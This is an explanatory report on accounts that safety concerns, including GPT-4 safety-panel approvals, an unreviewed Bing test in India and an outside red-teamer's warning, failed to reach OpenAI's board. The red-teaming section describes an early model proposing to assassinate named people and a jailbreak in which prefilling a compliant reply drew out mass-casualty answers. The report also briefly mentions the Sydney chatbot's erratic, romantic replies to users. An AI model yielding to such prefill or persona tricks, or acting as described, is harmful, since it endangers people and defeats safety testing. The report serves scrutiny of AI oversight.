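# Accounts of safety concerns failing to reach the OpenAI board, 2023 to 2024

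## OpenAI's board and how safety information was meant to reach it

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled it and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, but he returned within days. Since then, former directors, executives and employees have said that information about the safety or security of OpenAI's work did not reach the board, reached it in a misleading form, or reached it only through someone who suffered for sending it. Altman disputes the accusations about himself. Under oath in May 2026 he said "I was not trying to deceive the Board", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom, and he spoke of misunderstandings.

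Auditors use "escalation" to mean passing a concern to someone with the power to act on it. When a concern was about OpenAI's chief executive, or something he wanted to release, only the directors had more power than he did.

### A nonprofit board over a profit-seeking company

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., owned and controlled OpenAI GP LLC, which in turn controlled the for-profit business, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. OpenAI created the business in 2019 to raise money and moved nearly all its staff into it. By November 2023 Microsoft had a 49 percent stake in the business and supplied its computing power, but it had no say over who the directors were or what they decided.

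OpenAI's charter describes the directors' obligation in the words "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (quoted in Confino, 2023). A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit, and the directors' duty under the law is narrower than the charter's wording. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, they owe their duty to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes, which its Delaware certificate of incorporation gives as developing and distributing AI technology that will benefit the public. Under either wording, a director could vote against a profitable release on safety grounds without wronging the investors.

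A nonprofit's officers, not its board, run the organisation. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in the 2026 trial that nonprofit directors oversee the officers, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among their most important tasks. Musk's side paid Schizer for his opinion, but in The Mendocino Voice's (2026) account of the cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyer challenged his knowledge of AI and of the company's value, not his description of the directors' job.

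Six people sat on the board on the morning of 17 November 2023. An independent director is one who is not an employee.

| Director | Position | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Chairman of the board; president of OpenAI | No |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Yes |
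| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Yes |

In announcing Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) wrote that a majority of the board was independent. That was true of the four directors who remained, but only half of the six who had served just before his departure were independent. The board had also changed since the launch of ChatGPT a year earlier. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's companies, was a director in 2022, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. McCauley, who joined in 2018, and Toner, who joined in 2021, were on the board for both the launch and Altman's dismissal.

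OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board.

### The deployment safety board

The deployment safety board, or DSB, is a joint panel of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviews models before release, and it is separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft described it in an update prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crosses one has to go to the DSB before its first release or a later deployment. Staff then prepare a file recording how they identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial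 testing (people deliberately trying to make the model misbehave) and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. The review also covers the model's capabilities, which its makers do not fully know in advance. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, went through this process. Microsoft also runs its own review of products that use such models.

Microsoft's description of the joint review includes no step for reporting the result to the nonprofit's directors. A director who wanted to know whether a model had gone before the DSB would have had to ask someone and decide whether to believe the answer. This gap underlies the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, whose review Musk's lawyers accused Altman of misrepresenting.

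### How a director could learn of a safety problem

Most of what the directors knew came from the chief executive. Toner called him the board's "main conduit to the company" in an interview with the TED AI Show, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. McCauley similarly testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed.

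The three independent directors had careers elsewhere. Toner said in *Helen Toner*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that board members are not immersed among the employees as staff are. Her account of Altman's dismissal mentions a legal team working for the directors but no other help, and it is unclear whether they had any staff of their own. Without staff, a part-time director can ask only about things she already knows exist, so she cannot ask whether a launch had a safety review if nobody has told her about the launch. She also needs a second source to check the answers she gets. Without one, the board may have no way of noticing that the chief executive's account is inaccurate, since it has to judge each explanation alone. Toner said that Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any single case, and that the four directors who dismissed him lost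 confidence only after years of this.

Half the board worked at OpenAI every day, and Brockman and Sutskever hardly needed Altman to tell them what the company was building. But both held jobs in a company that Altman ran, and what they knew helped the independent directors only if they passed it on. Sutskever did eventually turn against Altman, and he told Altman of the dismissal, by Brockman's account in O'Brien (2023), *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*.

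The board could also hear from other executives, but Toner said two of them had not felt comfortable raising their concerns until October 2023, when the directors were already discussing whether to remove Altman. The two executives then told the directors that the atmosphere was toxic and that they could not trust Altman, and sent screenshots and documents in support. Toner added that they had since tried to minimise what they said.

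The evidence about ordinary staff is mixed. Toner said employees were afraid to go against Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dismissal, replied that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return. They signed that petition in a week when people feared for their jobs and shares, so it is weak evidence that nobody had concerns. Toner's explanation is also hard to test, because the fear she described would keep employees from criticizing Altman on the record.

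The board's remaining sources were outsiders and the press. Someone outside the company, such as a person with early access to a model, could write to a director if he knew which one to contact and was free to talk. Directors could follow news reports and social media without anyone's permission, but would learn only what was already public. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said of the launch in November 2022. By then, it was too late for any director to delay it.

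A month after the dismissal, OpenAI put another reporting route in writing. Its new safety framework created a Safety Advisory Group to review reports on the most advanced models and "send them concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors," according to ETV Bharat. Sending reports to both at once prevents leadership from softening them before the board sees them. The board also gained an explicit right to reverse leadership's decisions. However, *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* notes that the chief executive appoints the group's members and can override their advice. This route also covers only what the group reviews, so if a team skips an evaluation, there is no report to send and the directors must again rely on someone to tell them.

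### Timeline, November 2022 to the end of 2024

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **July 2023:** OpenAI sets up the Superalignment team, a group working on how to control AI systems more capable than people.
- **October 2023:** Two executives tell directors that they cannot trust Altman.
- **17 November 2023:** The board dismisses Altman and removes Brockman as chairman. Brockman resigns from the company the same day.
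- **29 November 2023:** Altman formally returns as chief executive, as Metz reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (2023), but not as a director.
- **29 November 2023:** Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo form the new board, which promises an independent review; Microsoft gains a non-voting observer, according to Crouse (2023), in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board*.
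- **18 December 2023:** OpenAI publishes the framework that lets the board reverse safety decisions.
- **March 2024:** Altman rejoins the board together with three new independent directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, whose backgrounds The Digital Insider's *OpenAI announces new board lineup and governance structure* lists.
- **May 2024:** OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team, amid a run of departures by safety-minded employees.
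- **May 2024:** The board creates a Safety and Security Committee to advise it.
- **28 May 2024:** The TED AI Show publishes Toner's interview.
- **August 2024:** Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, joins the board.
- **End of 2024:** OpenAI tells Rosie Campbell, a member of its AGI Readiness team, that it will dissolve the team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks).

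### Musk v. Altman

Much of the sworn evidence on these events comes from a lawsuit about a different matter. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its first years, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission. His two main claims were breach of charitable trust, meaning that the defendants had misused assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment. He also claimed that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach. OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit forever, and that he was trying to hinder a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

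Opening statements began in federal court in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that both main claims were filed after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict the same day and adopted it in a written order on 20 May.

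This result settles little, partly because the jurors never reached the merits. The first question on the verdict form was whether the deadline barred the charitable-trust claim. Jurors who answered yes were to skip the questions on whether OpenAI had breached the trust, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal commentary in Chinese, describes. The same rule applied to unjust enrichment. Even if the jurors had reached the merits, they could have found for either side without deciding whether Altman had misled his directors. The former directors' evidence on that point bore on his credibility and on how the nonprofit was governed.

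Musk said he would appeal, and on 19 May his lawyers asked for an early final judgment so that he could. As of 10 August 2026, the judge had not granted one, according to a commentary on Mondaq. She has sent the parties to mediation while a second phase, on competition law, goes ahead.

### Which evidence to trust most

Four kinds of evidence bear on what the board knew, and they do not deserve equal weight.

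This report gives the most weight to memos, messages and board announcements written at the time, because they were written before the outcome was known and their wording can't change as memories do. But these documents don't prove that what they say is true. The board's November 2023 announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" establishes only what the directors claimed that day, and OpenAI declined to give an example when reporters asked. Microsoft's description of the DSB likewise establishes only how the company said the process should work, and Microsoft wanted to look responsible.

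Sworn testimony ranks next, because witnesses who lie risk prosecution and the other side can cross-examine them. Witnesses can still have an interest in the outcome. Altman was a defendant, and Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified for the company, said his stake in it was worth more than $50 million. The jury saw only segments of McCauley's deposition, on video. Lawyers' questions are not testimony, as the judge reminded the jury. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested to Altman that Sutskever had told the board of a pattern of lying, and Altman disputed the characterisation. That exchange alone shows only what Molo alleged; Sutskever's own words would be needed to show what he told the board. Schizer's opinion that the board should not have tolerated certain conduct rests on the assumption that Musk's side would prove the facts.

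Interviews given under the speaker's own name rank third. Nobody cross-examines the speaker, but her reputation is at stake. Toner has explained that she still has a duty of confidentiality as a former director, and that lawyers might compare her public statements with her testimony under oath. That probably makes her careful about what she says, and it means that gaps in her account are not evidence that nothing happened.

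Reports based on anonymous sources rank last as evidence because readers cannot judge what the source saw or wanted. Such reports are sometimes right, and the people with the most to lose may only speak anonymously. Reuters reported in November 2023 that a staff letter about a research breakthrough had helped bring about Altman's dismissal, but Toner has since called the story "totally false".

This ranking of sources is a starting point, and a named interview that matches a document can outweigh uncorroborated testimony. Agreement between people is strongest as evidence when they have not discussed their accounts with each other. Toner and McCauley agree on a great deal, but they sat on the same board, made the same decision and later wrote an article together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

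## What directors say they were not told about ChatGPT and GPT-4

Helen Toner gave her fullest public account of these events in the TED AI Show interview of 28 May 2024. She called it her first long interview since OpenAI's investigation of Altman's dismissal closed, in a post reproduced in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that Altman had spent years "withholding information, misrepresenting things" and sometimes lying outright. She said he had not told the directors that ChatGPT was coming or that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said he had lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic.

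The last example bears on whether directors could believe Altman, but it did not involve safety information. McCauley testified about the same episode in 2026. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, an account of the trial, she said Altman had lied to another director about what McCauley wanted to happen with Toner's seat.

OpenAI's replies were mostly general. Bret Taylor's statement, read out at the end of the episode, cited an outside review of the dismissal but did not address any of Toner's examples, as Transformer pointed out. Altman said the next day that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. In court two years later, when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat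 With Musk*. These answers can't settle what happened in a particular case, but Altman did give a specific explanation about ChatGPT.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with little fanfare, describing it as a model that "interacts in a conversational way", according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Toner added some detail to her podcast account in a video deposition that the jury in Musk v. Altman watched in May 2026. Lopatto (2026), reporting from the courtroom, wrote that Toner had found out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter. This didn't surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She took it as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Daily Journal reported that she presented the launch as part of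 a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

Two other former directors testified on the same point. McCauley said that Altman had not informed the board of the decision to launch. Shivon Zilis said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Asked whether she had raised concerns about Altman internally, she said "there had been a couple of instances".

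Zilis was not one of the four directors who dismissed Altman a year later, so she has no need to justify that decision. But she is hardly neutral, because she works for Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, is the mother of four of his children, and testified in a lawsuit he brought.

Altman appears to accept the central fact, so the witnesses' interests matter less than usual here. In an interview after the podcast, he did not deny that the board had not been told, and he explained why. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, an online essay that examines Toner's claims one by one, quotes his explanation at length. He said OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research release and did not expect what followed. By his account, GPT-3.5, the model underneath it, had been available for about eight months, and OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 and was working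 out how to release it gradually. He also said he had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan".

The claim about expectations holds up fairly well. In reporting from The Atlantic that the essay quotes, employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Many employees who were not directly involved in the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. According to the essay, Toner's complaint draws much of its force from ChatGPT's later popularity, and it is unfair to hold Altman to an outcome nobody foresaw. These low expectations are a good reason not to read the silence as an attempt to hide something enormous. The same reporting also shows that the directors had little chance of hearing about the launch from anyone else, since some safety staff did not know about it themselves.

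However, the Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice before it began testing ChatGPT on the public, according to Business Standard. Microsoft was starting to build OpenAI's models into its search engine, Bing, and some of its employees feared that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new version. So at least some people close to the project thought the chatbot might attract wide interest. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to hear early, which the directors lacked, and the notice doesn't prove that Altman himself thought the launch was a major event. But it does show that OpenAI knew its plans weeks ahead and was willing to share them outside the company, and it would have taken little effort to send the directors a short message.

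Altman's point about GPT-3.5 is about a different question, whether ChatGPT was dangerous. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 since March 2022 through an API, an interface that lets one program call on another. The writer Andrew Mayne argued after the podcast that ChatGPT was a "much more aligned" version of that model, meaning that it behaved more as its makers intended, and he was confused about why the launch was such a big deal. This is a reasonable argument that ChatGPT added little risk per conversation. But a free website puts a model in front of people who have never written a program, and some harms, such as people trusting false answers, grow with the number of users. A board charged with public benefit might have wanted to discuss whether the change in audience mattered.

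The directors objected to not being told about the launch. The defence relies on Altman's judgement that the launch was too minor to report, but directors who had not heard of it could not question that judgement. If the chief executive alone decides what to report, the board can oversee only what he considers important.

How strange the omission looks also depends on what the board normally discussed. Directors who met only to check the accounts would not expect to hear about a research demonstration, but directors who discussed release plans would. Altman's statement that he had discussed a release plan with them at length therefore makes the omission harder to explain. He may have meant the plan for GPT-4, which he mentioned in the same statement. In that case, the directors knew a good deal about that larger launch but nothing about the earlier launch of ChatGPT.

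*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* treats the episode as serious only if Altman broke a rule or expectation that the board had set, and notes that nobody had made such a rule public by then. Zilis's later testimony offers some evidence of an expectation. If the board complained as strongly as she remembers, Altman knew from that point on that the directors wanted to hear about releases. But they could only have complained after learning of the launch, so her testimony does not establish that he broke an earlier expectation.

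These accounts describe a failure to notify the board of ChatGPT's launch, not a false statement about it. A standing request from the board for a dated list of planned public releases would have covered ChatGPT without anyone having to guess its importance. It would also have made any later omission a clear breach of an instruction. Without such a request, Altman could say that he had misjudged the launch's importance, and the board had no agreed standard to hold him to.

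### Three enhancements to GPT-4

Toner accused Altman of giving "inaccurate information" about safety processes without giving an example. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* concluded that the charge could be a big deal but that the public had no details or documents to judge it by. An example appeared the following spring in an excerpt from *The Optimist*, a book about Altman by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts.

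In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft, the deployment safety board (DSB), had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to the summary of Hagey's excerpt in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner asked for documentation and found that the DSB had approved only one, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025). OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023, so the directors still had time to object when the question came up.

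In this case the directors were told, incorrectly, that a safety panel had approved three contested changes, which gave them little reason to spend time on the changes. Only when a director asked to see the paperwork did she or he find that two of the three had no approval.

Altman might have made this mistake innocently, by misremembering or by hearing that the panel was content and taking that for a decision. According to Lopatto, Toner said in her deposition that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, and a loosely run panel can leave an honest person unsure what it has decided. It would also matter whether the panel had rejected the other two enhancements or had not yet ruled on them, because claiming approval after a refusal is much harder to excuse than claiming it while a decision is pending.

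thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's excerpt, counts the episode among the reasons that justified the dismissal and writes that Altman "explicitly claimed" the three approvals. That adds a reading of Hagey's reporting but no new evidence. All three summaries come from the one excerpt, and their agreement shows only that they report it consistently. Toner may also be behind both the excerpt and the podcast charge, since she was the person who made the check. The case would be much stronger if the panel's approvals and a record of what Altman told the board became public. Even so, the claim is specific enough for OpenAI to refute from its own files if it is false, which makes it more useful than the general charge of dishonesty.

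TBPN Digest also reports that the directors felt they lacked the technical depth to judge the risks of GPT models. That limits a part-time board, but it did not matter for this check. Toner could compare a statement about approvals with the approvals themselves without knowing whether an enhancement was dangerous.

If the board had asked the DSB to send every decision directly to the directors, including refusals and conditions, they would not have had to rely on Altman's account, and she would not have needed to check it.

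### The test in India

In a June 2024 New York Times article, also published by NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had resigned that April. He said some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the then-unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before testing it. By his account, the board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the system more widely.

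The "board" in Kokotajlo's story is the DSB. His account does not describe what the directors knew.

When The New York Times put the story to Microsoft, a spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed it. He said that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was also sceptical of Kokotajlo, pointing out that his only specific complaint rested on what "some employees believed" and that Microsoft denied it. That scepticism was fair on the evidence available in June 2024.

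Older statements by Microsoft are less decisive than Shaw's denial. The company told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. This confirms that testing there began long before GPT-4 existed, but it does not show which model the testers were using two years later. OpenAI had shared its next model with Microsoft by the summer of 2022, so Microsoft could have added it to the existing test.

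Mollman (2023) found a user's complaint about the chatbot, called Sydney, dated 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. The complaint fits Kokotajlo's description of strange behaviour, but a bad answer doesn't show which model produced it, and Microsoft told Mollman, too, that its tests had used earlier models. In February 2023, Microsoft released the chatbot more widely in a preview of the new Bing, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft confirmed in March that this preview had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Has Been Using OpenAI's New GPT-4 For Five-Weeks* (2023). This matches Shaw's date for the first release but doesn't establish what had happened in India before then.

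Evidence for the test has grown since then. Hagey's excerpt states that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Rosie Campbell, formerly of the AGI Readiness team, testified about the same incident at the trial, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She worked at OpenAI, not Microsoft, so she may have known of the test only second-hand. Together, the accounts of a named former employee, a reporter's insiders and a sworn witness make it more likely than not that an early GPT-4 reached users in India before the committee had ruled. Records of which model Microsoft was running there would settle the question.

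Microsoft dates the DSB's procedures to 2021, so a joint panel probably existed to give its approval in 2022, although Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" raises the possibility that none did. The panel may have taken its final form later. Either way, some procedure for joint review was in place, and a test on members of the public seems to be the kind of deployment it was meant to review.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman failed to tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 without the committee's approval. According to TBPN Digest's summary, the directors discovered this themselves. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test, which took place in India, as a red flag for the board. The accounts differ slightly on Altman's part in the breach. thezvi writes that he "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, while Kokotajlo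 blamed Microsoft for going ahead without approval and the committee for its inaction afterwards. If Microsoft acted alone, Altman's fault was failing to report the breach once he knew of it, but if he agreed to the test, he also had a personal reason not to mention it.

thezvi makes a further claim about the stakes, that results of the experiment entered the training data of later models and so may have affected AI systems permanently. The mechanism is plausible, because developers train models on text from the web and people wrote a great deal about Sydney. Most of that attention followed the public preview in February 2023, though, and it is hard to pin any such effect on a small test the previous year. The stronger reason to care about the India test is that it bypassed the only joint safeguard the two companies had, and users found the problem before the reviewers did.

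The directors, then, were not told that a model had gone out without a review, though no one appears to have told them that a review had taken place. A request for the DSB's decisions exposed the false count of approvals, but it would not have revealed the missing review, because the panel had made no decision to send. The directors could have asked for a list of every place where OpenAI's unreleased models were running, including at Microsoft, and compared it with the list of reviews. That would have worked only if someone at OpenAI knew what Microsoft was doing. If the panel itself learned of the test from complaints about Bing, it could have told a director in good faith, a few weeks earlier, that nothing had bypassed it.

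OpenAI's nonprofit directors could not order Microsoft to report to them, but they had authority over OpenAI, which supplied the model, and could have made Microsoft's early access conditional on notice of any test with the public.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Toner's complaint about the Startup Fund concerned money and candour. The fund's ownership did not affect the safety of any model, but the directors relied on Altman's account of his own interests just as they relied on his account of safety reviews.

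*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that directors were surprised that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund. His ownership meant that OpenAI's investors would not see any profits from it. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund either. In February 2024, OpenAI said that it had wanted to start quickly and that putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way, given the company's structure. It said it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary and that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. thezvi's summary of Hagey's excerpt similarly describes the ownership as temporary and for tax reasons. Altman's ownership ended in April 2024, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*.

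These explanations may well be true, and *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* points out that OpenAI would have run a serious risk by lying while the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, was investigating it. But the explanations only address whether Altman profited. If the chief executive legally owns a fund with the company's name on it, a director would want to hear that, and the reason for it, from him first. McCauley also testified that directors were concerned about Altman not disclosing potential conflicts of interest.

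Toner also made the stronger claim that Altman "constantly" told people he was an independent director with no financial interest in the company. If so, he gave wrong information as well as not disclosing the fund. The evidence for this claim is thin. The essay reports that a search found no public statement of that kind. The closest was Altman's remark to a Senate hearing that he had "no equity in OpenAI", which was true. He may have said more to the directors in private, but Toner has not published any such statement.

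Altman would have had to list the fund in an annual written declaration of interests if the form had asked directors what they legally owned and not just what they profited from. If it had asked only about profit, he could truthfully have left the fund off.

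## An outside tester's warning and a disputed staff letter

In the autumn of 2022, Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, told a member of OpenAI's nonprofit board about GPT-4. He had been using the model almost full-time for two months, and she had only seen a demonstration. Labenz had founded Waymark, a company that uses AI to make video advertisements, and he later became the host of The Cognitive Revolution, the podcast on which Toner appeared in 2025. He kept the story to himself for about a year, then told it within days of Altman's dismissal and again in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit.

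### Two months with GPT-4

OpenAI gave Waymark early access to GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before announcing the model, because Waymark had given useful feedback in the past. Labenz says he soon preferred the model to a web search or a visit to the doctor. When an OpenAI employee interviewed him as a customer and asked whether it might help with knowledge work, he concluded that the staff did not understand what they had built. He asked whether OpenAI had a safety review he could join, and it invited him to join its red team of adversarial testers.

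Nathan Labenz wrote in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that the group had about 30 people, that only half of them were active, and that most had little skill at prompting. He worked 80 hours a week without pay, and for a while he wrote about half the posts in the group's channel.

OpenAI had trained the first version to do whatever users asked but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When Labenz played an extremist who wanted to slow AI down, the model proposed assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI told the testers to expect refusals from a later "safety" version. That version refused a blunt question about how to kill as many people as possible, but it answered once Labenz typed the first words of a compliant reply for it. Staff told him they could not reproduce the failure, and he offered them screenshots.

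Despite these results, he told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4, because he thought it too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. He was worried about later models, since their abilities seemed to be growing much faster than OpenAI's control over them. He asked whether the company had set conditions for releasing GPT-4 and had a plan for later models. By his account, the staff were friendly and said they had a plan, but would not tell him anything about it.

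Companies have good reasons to keep their plans from outside testers, but the secrecy left Labenz unable to tell whether OpenAI had a sound plan or none. He told the staff that they had put him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone else, and they did not forbid him to do so.

### How the warning reached a director

Labenz first described the model to a few friends in AI safety research, hoping one of them would know a reason to relax. They had heard only rumours, and they advised him to go to the board before trying anyone outside the company. He asked them to put him in touch with a director.

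She told him she had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard it was good. Labenz remembers her saying she was confident she could get access if she wanted it. He urged her to try the model herself and to examine the gap between what it could do and how well OpenAI could control it. She thanked him and said she would look into it.

Soon afterwards, the staff who ran the red team called him to a video meeting and removed him from the programme. They said they had heard that he was talking to people outside OpenAI. A fellow tester he had consulted had told them. The director then wrote to him that she had spoken to the team and learned he was "guilty of indiscretions", and that she would handle the matter internally. She also assured him she would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely. Their correspondence ended there.

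OpenAI had a fair objection, because Labenz had described an unreleased product to outsiders, and many companies would remove a tester for that. But he had found the director through those outsiders, and he mentions no way for testers to contact the board directly, so a tester who followed the rules would have had nobody to tell except the team he was complaining about.

The director's check had a similar weakness. She took a complaint about the red team to the people who ran it, and the answer she passed on was about Labenz's discretion, which had no bearing on whether GPT-4's controls worked. She could have tested his warning about the controls by getting access to the model and typing in his prompts, probably in an afternoon. She may have done so later without his knowing.

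Her limited knowledge is compatible with Altman's statement, quoted earlier, that he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan, since directors can discuss a plan without having used the product. But the two accounts suggest that in late 2022 at least one director would have had to judge any plan for GPT-4 from a demonstration and what others had told her.

Labenz blames the director for not trying the model. He also blames Altman if Altman failed to make clear that she needed to pay attention to it. Labenz did not see what Altman told the board, so this second criticism is an inference from how little the director seemed to know. He doubts that his warning caused Altman's dismissal a year later and thinks it "planted a seed" at most.

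### OpenAI's side, and how far to trust the account

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to Labenz. He reports that staff told him he had seen only an early stage of the work, and he came to largely agree. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT with the weaker GPT-3.5, he ran his old test prompts on the first day and found its refusals far better than any he had seen on the red team. He also learned that Microsoft researchers had been studying GPT-4 in depth, and he wrote that he would not have worked nearly as hard had he known. He later told OpenAI that keeping testers so uninformed was a mistake, and by his account the company acknowledged this and said it would do some things differently.

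So part of Labenz's alarm was misplaced, and OpenAI might have prevented it by briefly telling him its plans. However, OpenAI was slow to fix at least one fault he reported. His prompt telling the model to act as a criminal who tricks people into revealing personal information worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo, which refused only the more blatant wording. Labenz says he wrote to OpenAI after each update and that staff thanked him for the feedback.

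He gives the only first-hand account of the approach to the director, and he warns that he has recalled her words so often that his memory may have altered them. His essay and podcast account agree on the main events, but this adds little support because both come from him. He did have reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI featured Waymark on its website and he worried about damaging the relationship. He also praises the company at length, which would be odd in someone trying to hurt it. The outline of his story is probably accurate, even if some of the quoted words are not.

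Documents could settle most of the remaining questions. The tester says the director replied in writing, so either of them could produce her reply. Any messages between the red team's staff and the director would show what they told her about him and whether they also answered his complaint about the controls. Her emails to other directors, or the board's minutes, would show whether she told anyone else.

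Labenz has since argued that governments should stop companies from cutting off testers who report concerns. Such a rule would have protected his place on the red team, but he would still have needed his friends' help to find a director. Even under OpenAI's December 2023 safety framework, his warning would have reached the directors only if staff had put it in a report.

### The reported letter about Q*

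On 22 November 2023, a day after OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before his dismissal about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The discovery came from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which had reportedly produced a model that could solve grade-school mathematics. According to Hetzner's *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (2023), this might be alarming because language models produce plausible text, while a sum has one right answer, so a model that reliably found it might be showing a more general ability to reason.

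Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. It reported that the researchers who wrote it did not immediately respond to requests for comment, which suggests that its reporters knew, or thought they knew, who they were. OpenAI declined to comment. The two sources described the letter as one factor in a longer list of the board's grievances.

Reuters also seems to have softened its story after first publishing it, though it is hard to be certain which copy came first. In the copy on the Indian news site NDTV, Reuters called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst that caused the board to oust Altman". In other copies, it called them key developments before the dismissal, which only hints at a cause. In the Jerusalem Post's copy, Reuters wrote that the researchers "sent" the board a letter. Other copies have them writing one, which leaves open whether they sent it.

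One source said that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told employees that a letter about Q* "precipitated the board's actions". OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held Bolton, disputed this in a statement that appears in The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023). Bolton said Murati had told employees what the media reports were about but had not commented on their accuracy. According to Hetzner's summary, Murati wrote to staff after Reuters had contacted the company. If Bolton is right, Murati was repeating the reporters' own claim to her staff, and a source then passed it back to Reuters as her view. Murati's message would show which description is accurate.

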